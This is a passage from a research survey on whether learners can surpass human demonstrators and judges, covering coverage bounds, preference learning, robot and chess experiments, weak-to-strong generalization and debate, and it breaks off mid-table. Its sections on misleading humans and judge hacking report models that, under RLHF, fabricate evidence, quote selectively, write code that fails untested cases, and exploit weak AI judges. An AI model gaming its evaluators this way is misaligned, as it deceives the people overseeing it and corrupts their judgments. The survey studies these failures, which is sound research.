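Problems with checkable answers are a clean test of exploration, because a program grades every new response correctly and there is no reward model to exploit. Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to measure what the model can reach. If a model solves a problem one time in 100, its expected pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its expected pass@256 is 92%.

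Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models' performance on mathematics, code and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Another trained model began nearly 30% ahead of its starting model but eventually fell behind.

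A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, especially over many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models solved. On the GSM8K school problems, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. So luck does not explain the starting model's advantage. In these experiments, training mostly increased the frequency of responses that the starting model already gave occasionally, and made some others rarer.

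Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, attribute this to the usual training algorithm, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares each solution's score with the group average. If every solution fails, every score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. When the model solves a problem one time in 1,000, all the solutions in a group of eight fail 99.2% of the time. The rare response in Xie and colleagues' two-response example goes unlearned for the same reason.

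Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, standard training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while Cai and colleagues' method raised it by 9.8 points over the starting models. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. The gain may come from the teacher's solutions, the choice of problems or both, since the main comparison doesn't separate them. The teacher's solutions do provide successful responses to problems the model always failed, which sampling could not.

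Help from a teacher is not always necessary. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the starting model's level when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. When both conditions held, the model improved clearly on kinds of problem where the starting model failed.

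The paper uses these conditions to explain the negative results on mathematics and code, which pretraining already covers well. The second condition also fits the example of an answer that needs two changes. If the model occasionally solves a problem, training can reinforce that success, and the improved model may then solve problems where it previously always failed.

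## Experiments in which learners outperform human demonstrators

Coverage depends on who wrote the responses, not on who judged them, so it limits a learner to human performance only if the responses come from people or from a policy that closely imitates them. Judges impose a separate limit when they can't tell which response is better.

### How far a covered policy can exceed its own data

Suppose that the true rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and that a policy may give no response more than C times as often as the reference model does. The best such policy samples only from the top 1/C of the reference model's responses, giving each one C times as often. Its coverage coefficient is C, and its average reward is C × φ(z) standard deviations above the reference model's, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the cutoff for the top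 1/C.

The table compares this policy with best-of-n sampling. The last column subtracts the simplified penalty √(C/n) for 10,000 comparisons, assuming one standard deviation is 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

| C | Top 1/C of responses (standard deviations above the mean) | Best of C samples | Gain in reward after the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.54 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 0.17 |
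| 1,000 | 3.37 | 3.24 | 0.02 |

If expert answers average two standard deviations above the reference model's, a policy with C of about 17 matches them. If they average four standard deviations above, C has to be about 12,000, which makes the penalty larger than the reward scale. How easily a covered policy can outperform humans therefore depends on how far the reference model trails them and how much its responses vary.

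Assuming a normal distribution also implies that a better but rarer response always exists. If responses are either right or wrong, as in the earlier example of working code, selection can at best return a right one, and it can't improve a model that is never right at any C.

Best-of-n sampling does slightly worse than the ideal policy with C = n, because about a third of the time none of the n draws is in the top 1/n. Matching the average of the top 1/C takes about 1.6C samples.

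Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a more general result for selection with an imperfect reward model. Their comparator can be any policy whose probability of giving any response is at most C times the reference model's. Rejection sampling can imitate such a policy by drawing responses from the reference model and accepting each with a suitable probability, which averages 1/C. With C = 100, the chance that no draw is accepted is 37% after 100 draws and 1% after 460.

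Drawing more samples also gives the selection more chances to find the reward model's errors. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, the regret bound is, up to constants and for rewards between 0 and 1,

exp(−N/C) + √N × ε

where N is the number of samples. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.22 at N = 460 and 1 at N = 10,000, where it is uninformative. They also prove that some problems make any method that relies on such a reward model lose at least a quarter of √C × ε, or 0.025 here.

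One alternative to best-of-N weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold and gives no weight to responses below it. These weights maximize expected reward when the average ratio is limited rather than the largest one. With a limit of C = 10 and normally distributed rewards, they raise the gain from 1.75 to 1.87 standard deviations. In tests on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the alternative didn't lose accuracy with more samples.

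### Learning a backflip from comparisons

A simulated backflip is the best-known early example of a learner doing something its teachers did not demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without any demonstration or programmed reward. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better one in each pair. The system fitted a reward function to these choices with a Bradley-Terry model while reinforcement learning trained the policy to maximize it. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip repeatedly and land upright each time.

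People can easily recognize a backflip, but they would struggle to make a body so unlike their own perform one. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for such tasks. They supplied the comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it, so the experiment shows that the method can produce a backflip but doesn't measure how well it does so.

The other experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used tasks with a known score, which was hidden from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. On Q*bert, for example, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

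The backflip is consistent with the lower bounds because the data was not fixed. The first clips came from an untrained policy, which would almost never flip. Later clips came from the current policy, so a judge who preferred clips with a little more rotation would have seen more rotation in the next ones. This case favors online learning because partial progress earns a better label.

Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that collected every comparison at the start of training, and it did poorly. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

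### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

A learner can sometimes outperform a fixed set of demonstrations if someone ranks them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX fits a reward function that gives a higher total to the better demonstration in each pair, then trains a policy on that reward function in the simulator without further labels.

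The main Atari experiment used 12 demonstrations per game, which give 66 comparisons. For most games, Brown and colleagues cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from the demonstrations. T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221.

The demonstrators in that experiment were partly trained AI agents, and the rankings came from the games' true scores. A smaller experiment used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score.

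| Game | Best human demonstration | T-REX average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

The last two games require the player to find a way through a maze and balance several objectives. T-REX also scored 0 on Hero, a similar game, when trained on demonstrations from AI agents. The averages are for the best of three training runs, and picking that run requires the true score, which a developer using T-REX would not have.

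Paid workers ranked the AI agents' demonstrations by watching videos. Their majority choices agreed with the true scores 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

In the simulated robot tasks, where the goal is to run forward as fast as possible, better demonstrations traveled farther. A reward function that captures this can correctly rank speeds that no demonstration reached. The best of the weakest HalfCheetah demonstrations traveled 12.5 units, and T-REX traveled 46.9 with a similar crawling gait. In terms of feature coverage, the rankings gave information about the direction "faster", and the learner moved further in that direction. This is the same kind of extrapolation as going from one cited source to three in the earlier example, and it works only if going faster is still better at speeds beyond those demonstrated.

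T-REX can do much worse than the best demonstration when the reward function it learns is wrong. On Ant, another simulated robot, the reward it learned from the better of two sets of demonstrations tracked the true reward poorly, and the robot traveled 7 units, compared with 55 in the best demonstration.

A high score also doesn't prove the reward function was right. On Q*bert, the learned reward function predicted true scores poorly, yet T-REX scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800. The policy had found a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, luring an enemy into jumping off the edge.

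Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a person to rank demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to imitate unranked demonstrations, then makes worse versions of it by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks these versions by noise, on the assumption that more noise means worse performance, and applies T-REX to the ranking. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again with partly trained agents as demonstrators and the best of three runs. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost by 9.5 points on average while the best demonstration won by 14.

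They also prove a condition under which a learner is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator:

best possible value − demonstrator's value > optimization error + 2 × largest reward error / (1 − γ)

γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The optimization error measures how far the learned policy's behavior is from the best policy's. If γ = 0.99 and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100. A reward error of at most 0.01 in every situation makes the last term 2. The learned policy can then beat a demonstrator who falls 3 points short of the best possible value if the optimization error is below 1.

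The condition uses the largest error in any situation, including situations that no demonstration reached. An error of 0.5 in a single situation makes the last term 100, so the condition can't hold. The theorem, like the guarantees for greedy learners, therefore requires accuracy far beyond the data. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may still succeed without meeting it, as T-REX and D-REX often did.

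*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a different way to learn from demonstrators of mixed skill, describes two weaknesses of these methods. Training on a fixed learned reward can lead the agent into situations that don't appear in the demonstrations, and in more complex tasks, adding more noise may not make performance steadily worse.

### Summaries preferred to human-written ones

The classic result for language models comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started from models trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, fitted a reward model to them and trained policies against it with a KL penalty.

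A 1.3-billion-parameter policy learned from comparisons between summaries, and labelers preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that only imitated the posters won 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained the same way as the first won about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for the greater length of its summaries.

But the posters were a weak standard. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) asked annotators to write ideal summaries for posts from the same dataset, and evaluators preferred these to the posters' summaries 72% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that beats the posters 65% to 70% of the time would beat the annotators only about 42% to 48% of the time. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different judges and posts.

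In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human ones 35% of the time. The paper's method had a model revise its summaries using written feedback, chose the best of several revisions, and then trained on the chosen ones. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human ones 51% of the time, a tie within the margin of error.

Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons of summaries from the starting policy, later policies and the posters, and retrained on all the data as new batches arrived. The final policy could therefore learn from judgments of earlier policies' improvements as well as from the human text. As in the gold-reward experiments, training too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse than the posters', and the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

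### Robots that pass their operators

Recent robot experiments provide clearer evidence, because success on a physical task doesn't depend on a judge's taste. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained policies for five manipulation tasks, such as packaging phones, on up to 96 robots. The table shows average success rates across the tasks. The human operators' rate is calculated from the reported gap of 16.7 points.

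| Policy or operator | Average success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 36.3 |
| After training on human corrections | 81.0 |
| Human operators controlling the robots remotely | 80.6 |
| After further learning from the fleet's own experience | 97.3 |

Training on people's corrections brought the policy up to the level of the robots' remote operators. After a final stage of training with no new demonstrations or corrections, the policy beat the operators on all five tasks. Controlling a robot remotely is harder than doing the task by hand, so this result doesn't show that the robots outperform people in general.

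But the robots' own attempts are not always enough. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) improved robot policies by training on automatically generated preferences. It also varied how many human demonstrations were in the data.

| Demonstrations in the data | Lift: success (%) | Can: success (%) | Square: success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy before preference training | 44.0 | 42.7 | 39.3 |
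| None, only the policy's own attempts | 32.7 | 64.7 | 51.3 |
| 40 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 |

Without demonstrations in the data, preference training improved two tasks and made the third worse. With 40 demonstrations, success on two of the tasks was near or above 90%. Coverage is a likely reason, since the demonstrations contain good behavior that a policy failing more than half the time rarely produces. The method uses a fixed number of reference demonstrations to generate its preferences in every condition, so even the one without demonstrations in the data relied on some human examples.

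### Combining parts of different attempts

A learner that selects whole responses can't produce anything better than the best response in the pool. In tasks with several steps, a learner can do better by joining the good part of one attempt to the good part of another.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and an attempt gets each step right half the time, independently. On average, one attempt in 1,024 is perfect. In 100 attempts, the best one typically has eight or nine steps right, and the chance that any is perfect is only 9%. But each step goes right in about 50 of the 100 attempts. A learner that can tell which action is better at each step can combine those actions into a perfect attempt, even if none of the 100 was perfect.

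Such a learner relies on step coverage instead of trajectory coverage. It therefore needs situations that recur regardless of how the earlier steps went, and labels that give information about individual steps. Comparisons of whole attempts can fail to give that information, as the example with actions X and Y showed.

T-REX and the backflip experiment both get some information about individual steps. Their reward functions add up separate scores for each step, and the learners train on comparisons of short clips as well as, or instead of, complete attempts. A judge who likes the takeoff in one clip and the landing in another gives the learner evidence about both.

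For this purpose, robot learning often uses a value function, which estimates how well the task is likely to go from a given situation. *ROVE* (2026) trained humanoid robots this way on a mixture of their own attempts and human interventions. Its average success rate was higher than that of a simpler method that filters the data and imitates what remains. The paper attributes the gap largely to how ROVE uses bad examples. A failed attempt can still show which situations lead to failure, and it may contain useful steps that filtering throws away.

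The robots also collected new attempts in each round. Success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. The figures don't show how much of the rise came from better use of old data and how much came from new data.

Language models must generalize to combine examples in this way, because exactly the same preceding text rarely appears twice. A model can join the opening of one proof to the ending of another only if it treats the two proofs' openings as equivalent.

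### When all the data comes from people

If people write every response in a dataset, its support is human behavior. The top 1/C calculation still applies, now to human responses. With C = 100, a policy could match the best 1% of them, which are far better than the average human response. The guarantee doesn't cover responses that people never give, unless shared features extend the evidence to them.

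A learner can outperform every individual who contributed to its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 50 million parameters on transcripts of human chess games, limiting each model to games between players below a maximum rating. They sampled at a temperature close to zero, so the models nearly always played the most likely move. The models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but a third, limited to 1500, did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of diversity in the data.

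Plain imitation provably can't outperform the best expert. A model that exactly copies the mixture of its experts earns the average of their rewards, and the best expert earns at least that much. Sampling at low temperature helps because it works like a majority vote. Suppose players choose the best move in a position 40% of the time and each of three bad moves 20% of the time. A perfect imitator chooses the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature close to zero it would choose that move nearly always.

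This is possible without any reward labels because the human data covers each move well, even though it barely covers the whole game. Always playing the most common human move, which humans choose 40% of the time, gives a coverage ratio of 2.5 at each position. Over 40 such moves, the ratio for the whole game is 2.5^40, or about 8 × 10^15, so almost no human at this level would play the entire game that way.

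The vote fails when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of them fall for a trap, the low-temperature model plays the losing move every time. Preference labels from a stronger judge could correct this, because the data contains both the mistake and the better move.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two further ways an imitator can beat its sources. The imitator can rely on each expert for the questions that expert knows best, provided experts mostly speak within their expertise. It can also combine skills from several experts in one answer, if the data is diverse enough and includes examples of such combinations. The paper's framework does not cover the discovery of new skills, such as the backflip.

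Some methods deliberately keep the learner close to the human demonstrators. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) first train a policy to imitate expert demonstrations and then improve it with online comparisons. To keep exploration safe, the learner may try only policies within a maximum distance of the imitation policy. This maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations, so 100 times as many demonstrations cut it to a tenth.

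Regret in the online phase provably falls to zero as the number of demonstrations grows, if the demonstrator is already optimal. If a better policy exists, the same rule excludes it from the permitted set once there are enough demonstrations, so the judges never compare its behavior with the expert's.

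## Experiments in which the judge is weaker than the system

A learner can outperform its demonstrators only if the labels favor the better behavior. The limits described so far depend on which responses the labels cover, but labels can also be systematically biased. Covering more responses doesn't remove this bias, because the same judge repeats its errors on new responses.

### How a judge's bias enters the guarantees

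*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes offline learning from ratings, where a person scores each response instead of comparing two. In its model, the average score may stretch or compress differences in true reward but must keep responses in the right order. In the main example, true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average score is the square of the true reward, so a response worth 0.1 scores 0.01 on average.

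Their Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on a standard pessimistic learner's regret when the data covers every response equally. Ignoring constants, 10,000 ratings with a noise variance of 1 determine an average score to within about 0.01, so without distortion the learner could detect reward differences of about that size. With the squared distortion, a response worth 0.1 scores only 0.01 more than a worthless one, so the learner can lose about 0.1. Regret then falls in proportion to n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), and halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help. The bound still goes to zero as data accumulates, so this kind of bias slows learning but doesn't stop it.

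In Theorem 1 of Ji and colleagues, noise in the ratings keeps the regret constant however large the dataset. For each dataset size, they construct a problem in which the data covers the best response well and a huge number of worse ones barely at all. The ratings contain extreme outliers, and a single outlier in a worse response's favor can outweigh a penalty based only on the variance. If the learner knows the full distribution of the noise and sets its penalty to match, the regret again falls as the dataset grows.

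Both theorems concern ratings. For comparisons, Ji and colleagues first assume the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which has no bias, and recover the usual 1/√n rate. They then let the same distortion affect the judge's choices. With the squared distortion, a judge comparing responses worth 0.1 and 0 picks the better one 50.25% of the time instead of 52.5%, and detecting the preference takes about 100 times as many labels. They also prove that when ratings and comparisons are equally biased and the noise variance of the ratings is at most 4, choosing between two responses takes fewer ratings than comparisons. The theoretical advantage of comparisons therefore comes from assuming that people are less biased when they compare, an assumption Ji and colleagues think is reasonable.

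The bias does permanent harm when it puts responses in the wrong order. The theorems on preference data measure regret by whatever reward generates the labels. Let quality be what the developer actually wants, and let a judge's overrating of a response be the judge's reward minus its quality. Then

regret in quality = regret in the judge's reward + average overrating of the learned policy − average overrating of the comparator

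More data and better coverage shrink only the first term on the right. Suppose a terse correct answer has quality 1 and a fluent wrong answer has quality 0, but the judge's rewards for them are 0.6 and 0.8. The judge then prefers the wrong answer 55% of the time. A learner that follows the majority of 100 comparisons picks the wrong answer about 84% of the time, and with 1,000 comparisons it does so about 99.9% of the time. Pessimism doesn't help, because the data covers both answers thoroughly. Training also steers the policy toward responses that the judge overrates, just as a greedy learner moves toward responses that its fitted reward overrates.

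*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and biased in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been random noise around the same opinions, removing those annotators would have changed the averages much less. The result doesn't establish whether the removed or the remaining annotators were closer to the truth.

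### Answers that convince people without being correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training leads models to exploit human errors. It used tasks with known answers to measure human approval and correctness separately.

In the first task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. It picked one of two options and argued for it, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against two reward models. One had learned from human judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. The second task was programming, where ten students had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could write and run their own tests. The model was rewarded for programs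 that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' errors before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted before and after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
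| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how the model presented wrong answers. In the first row, evaluators chose between two options and were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained models made up evidence or quoted it selectively, and wrote less readable programs that failed only on cases evaluators didn't test. Fresh labels on the trained models' answers would have improved coverage, but they would have contained more errors than labels on the starting models' answers. So collecting comparisons in rounds, which helps when coverage is poor, could make labeling errors worse.

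The evaluators were limited mainly by time. They had only three minutes for a long passage, while Wen and colleagues took the correct answers from people who had no time limit. The experiment is therefore good evidence about judges who can't check everything, but it can't show what happens when no amount of time would be enough.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, but in the paper's Marketplace benchmark, misleading language such as unverified claims and deliberately vague wording became more common.

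### Training against an AI judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Another language model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer, and its verdict was the reward. The judge scored every solution the policy produced during training, so no reward model had to generalize to unfamiliar responses. Any harm therefore came from the judge's errors and not from poor coverage.

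The table shows results on 200 test problems for the smaller policy, which is smaller than all of these judges.

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted, start and step 150 (%) | Solutions that were correct, start and step 150 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |

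When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, the smaller policy ended at 32%, about where it started, so the weaker judges caused its large losses when they supplied the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers but had no detectable gain with any AI judge.

In one accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Accepting a wrong answer is a typical error for AI judges. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that its three best judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers and the rest by rejecting right ones.

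A policy can exploit a judge that is no weaker than itself. Almost all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy, and a larger lead over the policy did not delay exploitation. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner. How deeply the policy exploited the judge depended more on how well the judge separated right from wrong answers at the start (rank correlation −0.69 over 12 pairings). Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of its lead. The policies were also tiny, and a KL penalty, which the training did not use, might have limited the exploitation.

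### Strong models trained on weak labels

A pretrained model already knows a great deal about many tasks and may use that knowledge to interpret the labels it is trained on. It might then correct a biased judge, which it could never do if it reproduced the labels exactly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human judge.

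They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with errors. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their main measure is the share of the gap that the weak labels recover:

performance gap recovered = (student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

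If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels 70%, and the student trained on correct labels 80%, then training on the supervisor's labels closes 50% of the gap between the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by training directly on weak labels | Best results with other methods |
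| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, with models of intermediate size labeling for one another in turn |
| Predicting preferences for ChatGPT's responses | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 30% to 40% |

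The student nearly always outperformed its supervisor. On the language benchmarks, the best method added a loss term that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The preference task matters most for RLHF because it is the reward model's job, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues reached 30% to 40% only after making two changes. They first trained the student to generate the responses in the comparison data, without the labels, which added about 10 to 20 points. They also used the correct labels to pick the best point to stop training, which they call "cheating" because a developer with only weak labels could not do it.

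Stopping training early helps because the student gradually learns the supervisor's mistakes. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained directly on weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, possibly because a small model's errors are hard for a larger one to predict. Burns and colleagues warn that future models trained on human text may be very good at predicting human errors, so imitation could be a bigger problem with human judges. Their students' pretraining data may also have included examples of the tasks written by people who could do them. Both differences would make the results too optimistic.

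The experiments don't test coverage, because the student's test questions came from the same datasets as its training questions. They also don't include training a policy against the reward model, so the reward model's accuracy on responses from a policy that exploits its errors is unknown. The correct labels for the preference task were human judgments, so even a student that recovered them perfectly would only have matched human judgment.

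Feature coverage assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features. On a subset of the language benchmarks, a linear scorer fitted to correct labels on the largest model's frozen final-layer states was right 72% of the time, while training the whole network gave 82%. The right answers were therefore not fully linear in the pretrained features. When the researchers first trained the network on weak labels and then fitted the linear scorer to correct ones, accuracy rose to 78%, so even training on flawed labels brought the features closer to meeting the linearity assumption.

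### Later work on weak labels

Theorists have since examined when a student can be expected to beat its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error in classification and finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. It also recommends against training for too long, which fits the overfitting that Burns and colleagues observed. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) considers a learner that has some data from a related source and weak labels for the target task, both of them biased. It proves that training on a mixture of the two generally doesn't converge to the right answer, however much data there is.

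*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the harm from supervisors that have learned a shortcut, for example because one group of people is rare in the data. The method trains the student on the weak labels, then retrains it on the examples where it is most confident. This can help only if the student's confident predictions don't rely on the shortcut.

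*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors and has the student learn how much weight to give each. Training starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without information about which one that was. But an error that all the supervisors make would pass the initial filter, just as an ensemble of reward models misses errors that all its members share.

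*Trust Functions* (2026) has the student learn which of the weak supervisor's labels to trust, and describes its results as nearly lossless. It notes that in earlier work, students trained on weak labels still trailed those trained on correct ones, and confidently wrong labels could destabilize training when the data shifted. A rule for choosing labels is therefore most useful if it can reject labels even when the supervisor is confident in them.

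### Reward models trained on easy problems

Developers can collect reliable labels on easy problems instead of accepting poor labels on hard ones, and rely on the reward model to generalize. This is a practical test of feature coverage. It can work only if what makes a solution good on easy problems also makes it good on hard ones.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained Llemma language models and reward models on solutions and labels from levels 1 to 3 only, then tested them on all five levels. Most of the reward models scored each step of a solution, either alone or together with the final answer.

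Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote on the final answer, weighting each solution by its score from the reward model. The weighted vote did better than an unweighted one, and the gain was larger on the hard problems than on the easy ones. With 1,024 samples per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the problems using the weighted vote, compared with 46.0% using an unweighted vote over 256 samples. Picking the single highest-scoring solution did worse than the weighted vote, and they suggest overoptimization as a possible reason.

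Reinforcement learning gave much weaker evidence of transfer. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels, but nearly all the improvement was on easy problems. The published percentages correspond to 238 easy and 262 hard test problems. The table shows results for the better of the two sets of training solutions.

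| Training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 105 | 39 |
| Then reinforcement learning (PPO) on easy problems, rewarding correct final answers | 121 | 40 |
| Or PPO on all problems, with the reward model scoring the hard ones | 128 | 42 |
| Or repeated DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 128 | 42 |
| Or repeated DPO on all problems, with the reward model scoring the hard ones | 118 | 28 |

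A gain of three hard problems is within sampling error, and one of the methods solved eleven fewer after training on hard problems with the reward model's scores. On the other set of training solutions, PPO on all problems raised the number of hard problems solved from 32 to 39. The reward model was thus good enough to help choose among a fixed policy's solutions, but there is little sign that it could teach a policy to solve harder problems. The same contrast would appear if the reward model's errors mattered more once training pushed the policy towards them.

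A 34-billion-parameter model used a reward model trained only on introductory programming problems to choose the best of 16 programs. This raised the share of fully correct programs from 3.3% to 10.7% on interview-level problems and from 0% to 3% on competition problems. The gain on competition problems is only three programs, because there were 100 of those problems.

Sun and colleagues cite concurrent work by Hase and colleagues, who found that training a model on easy questions is a strong baseline for harder multiple-choice questions. In the cases Sun and colleagues compared, training on easy solutions alone lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points. Some of the transfer may therefore come from pretraining, since Llemma learned from mathematical text before it saw any labels. People can solve all five levels, so the experiments don't test whether a reward model would recognize a good solution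 of a kind that appears nowhere in human writing. The distribution shift is also mainly in the prompts, whereas coverage coefficients measure a shift in responses.

### Critics and debates that help the judge

Another approach is to correct the labels themselves by helping the judge. A second model can criticize an answer, or two models can debate which answer is right while the judge decides. In the usual baseline, called consultancy, one model argues for one answer with no opponent.

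*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarizes the early results, which were mixed. An AI critic evaluated answers better than individual people did, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. Debate helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text the judge couldn't read.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate when the judge could see the whole problem. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second copy acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Programs checked whether the answers were actually correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge compared with consultancy, on a score that averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

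| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
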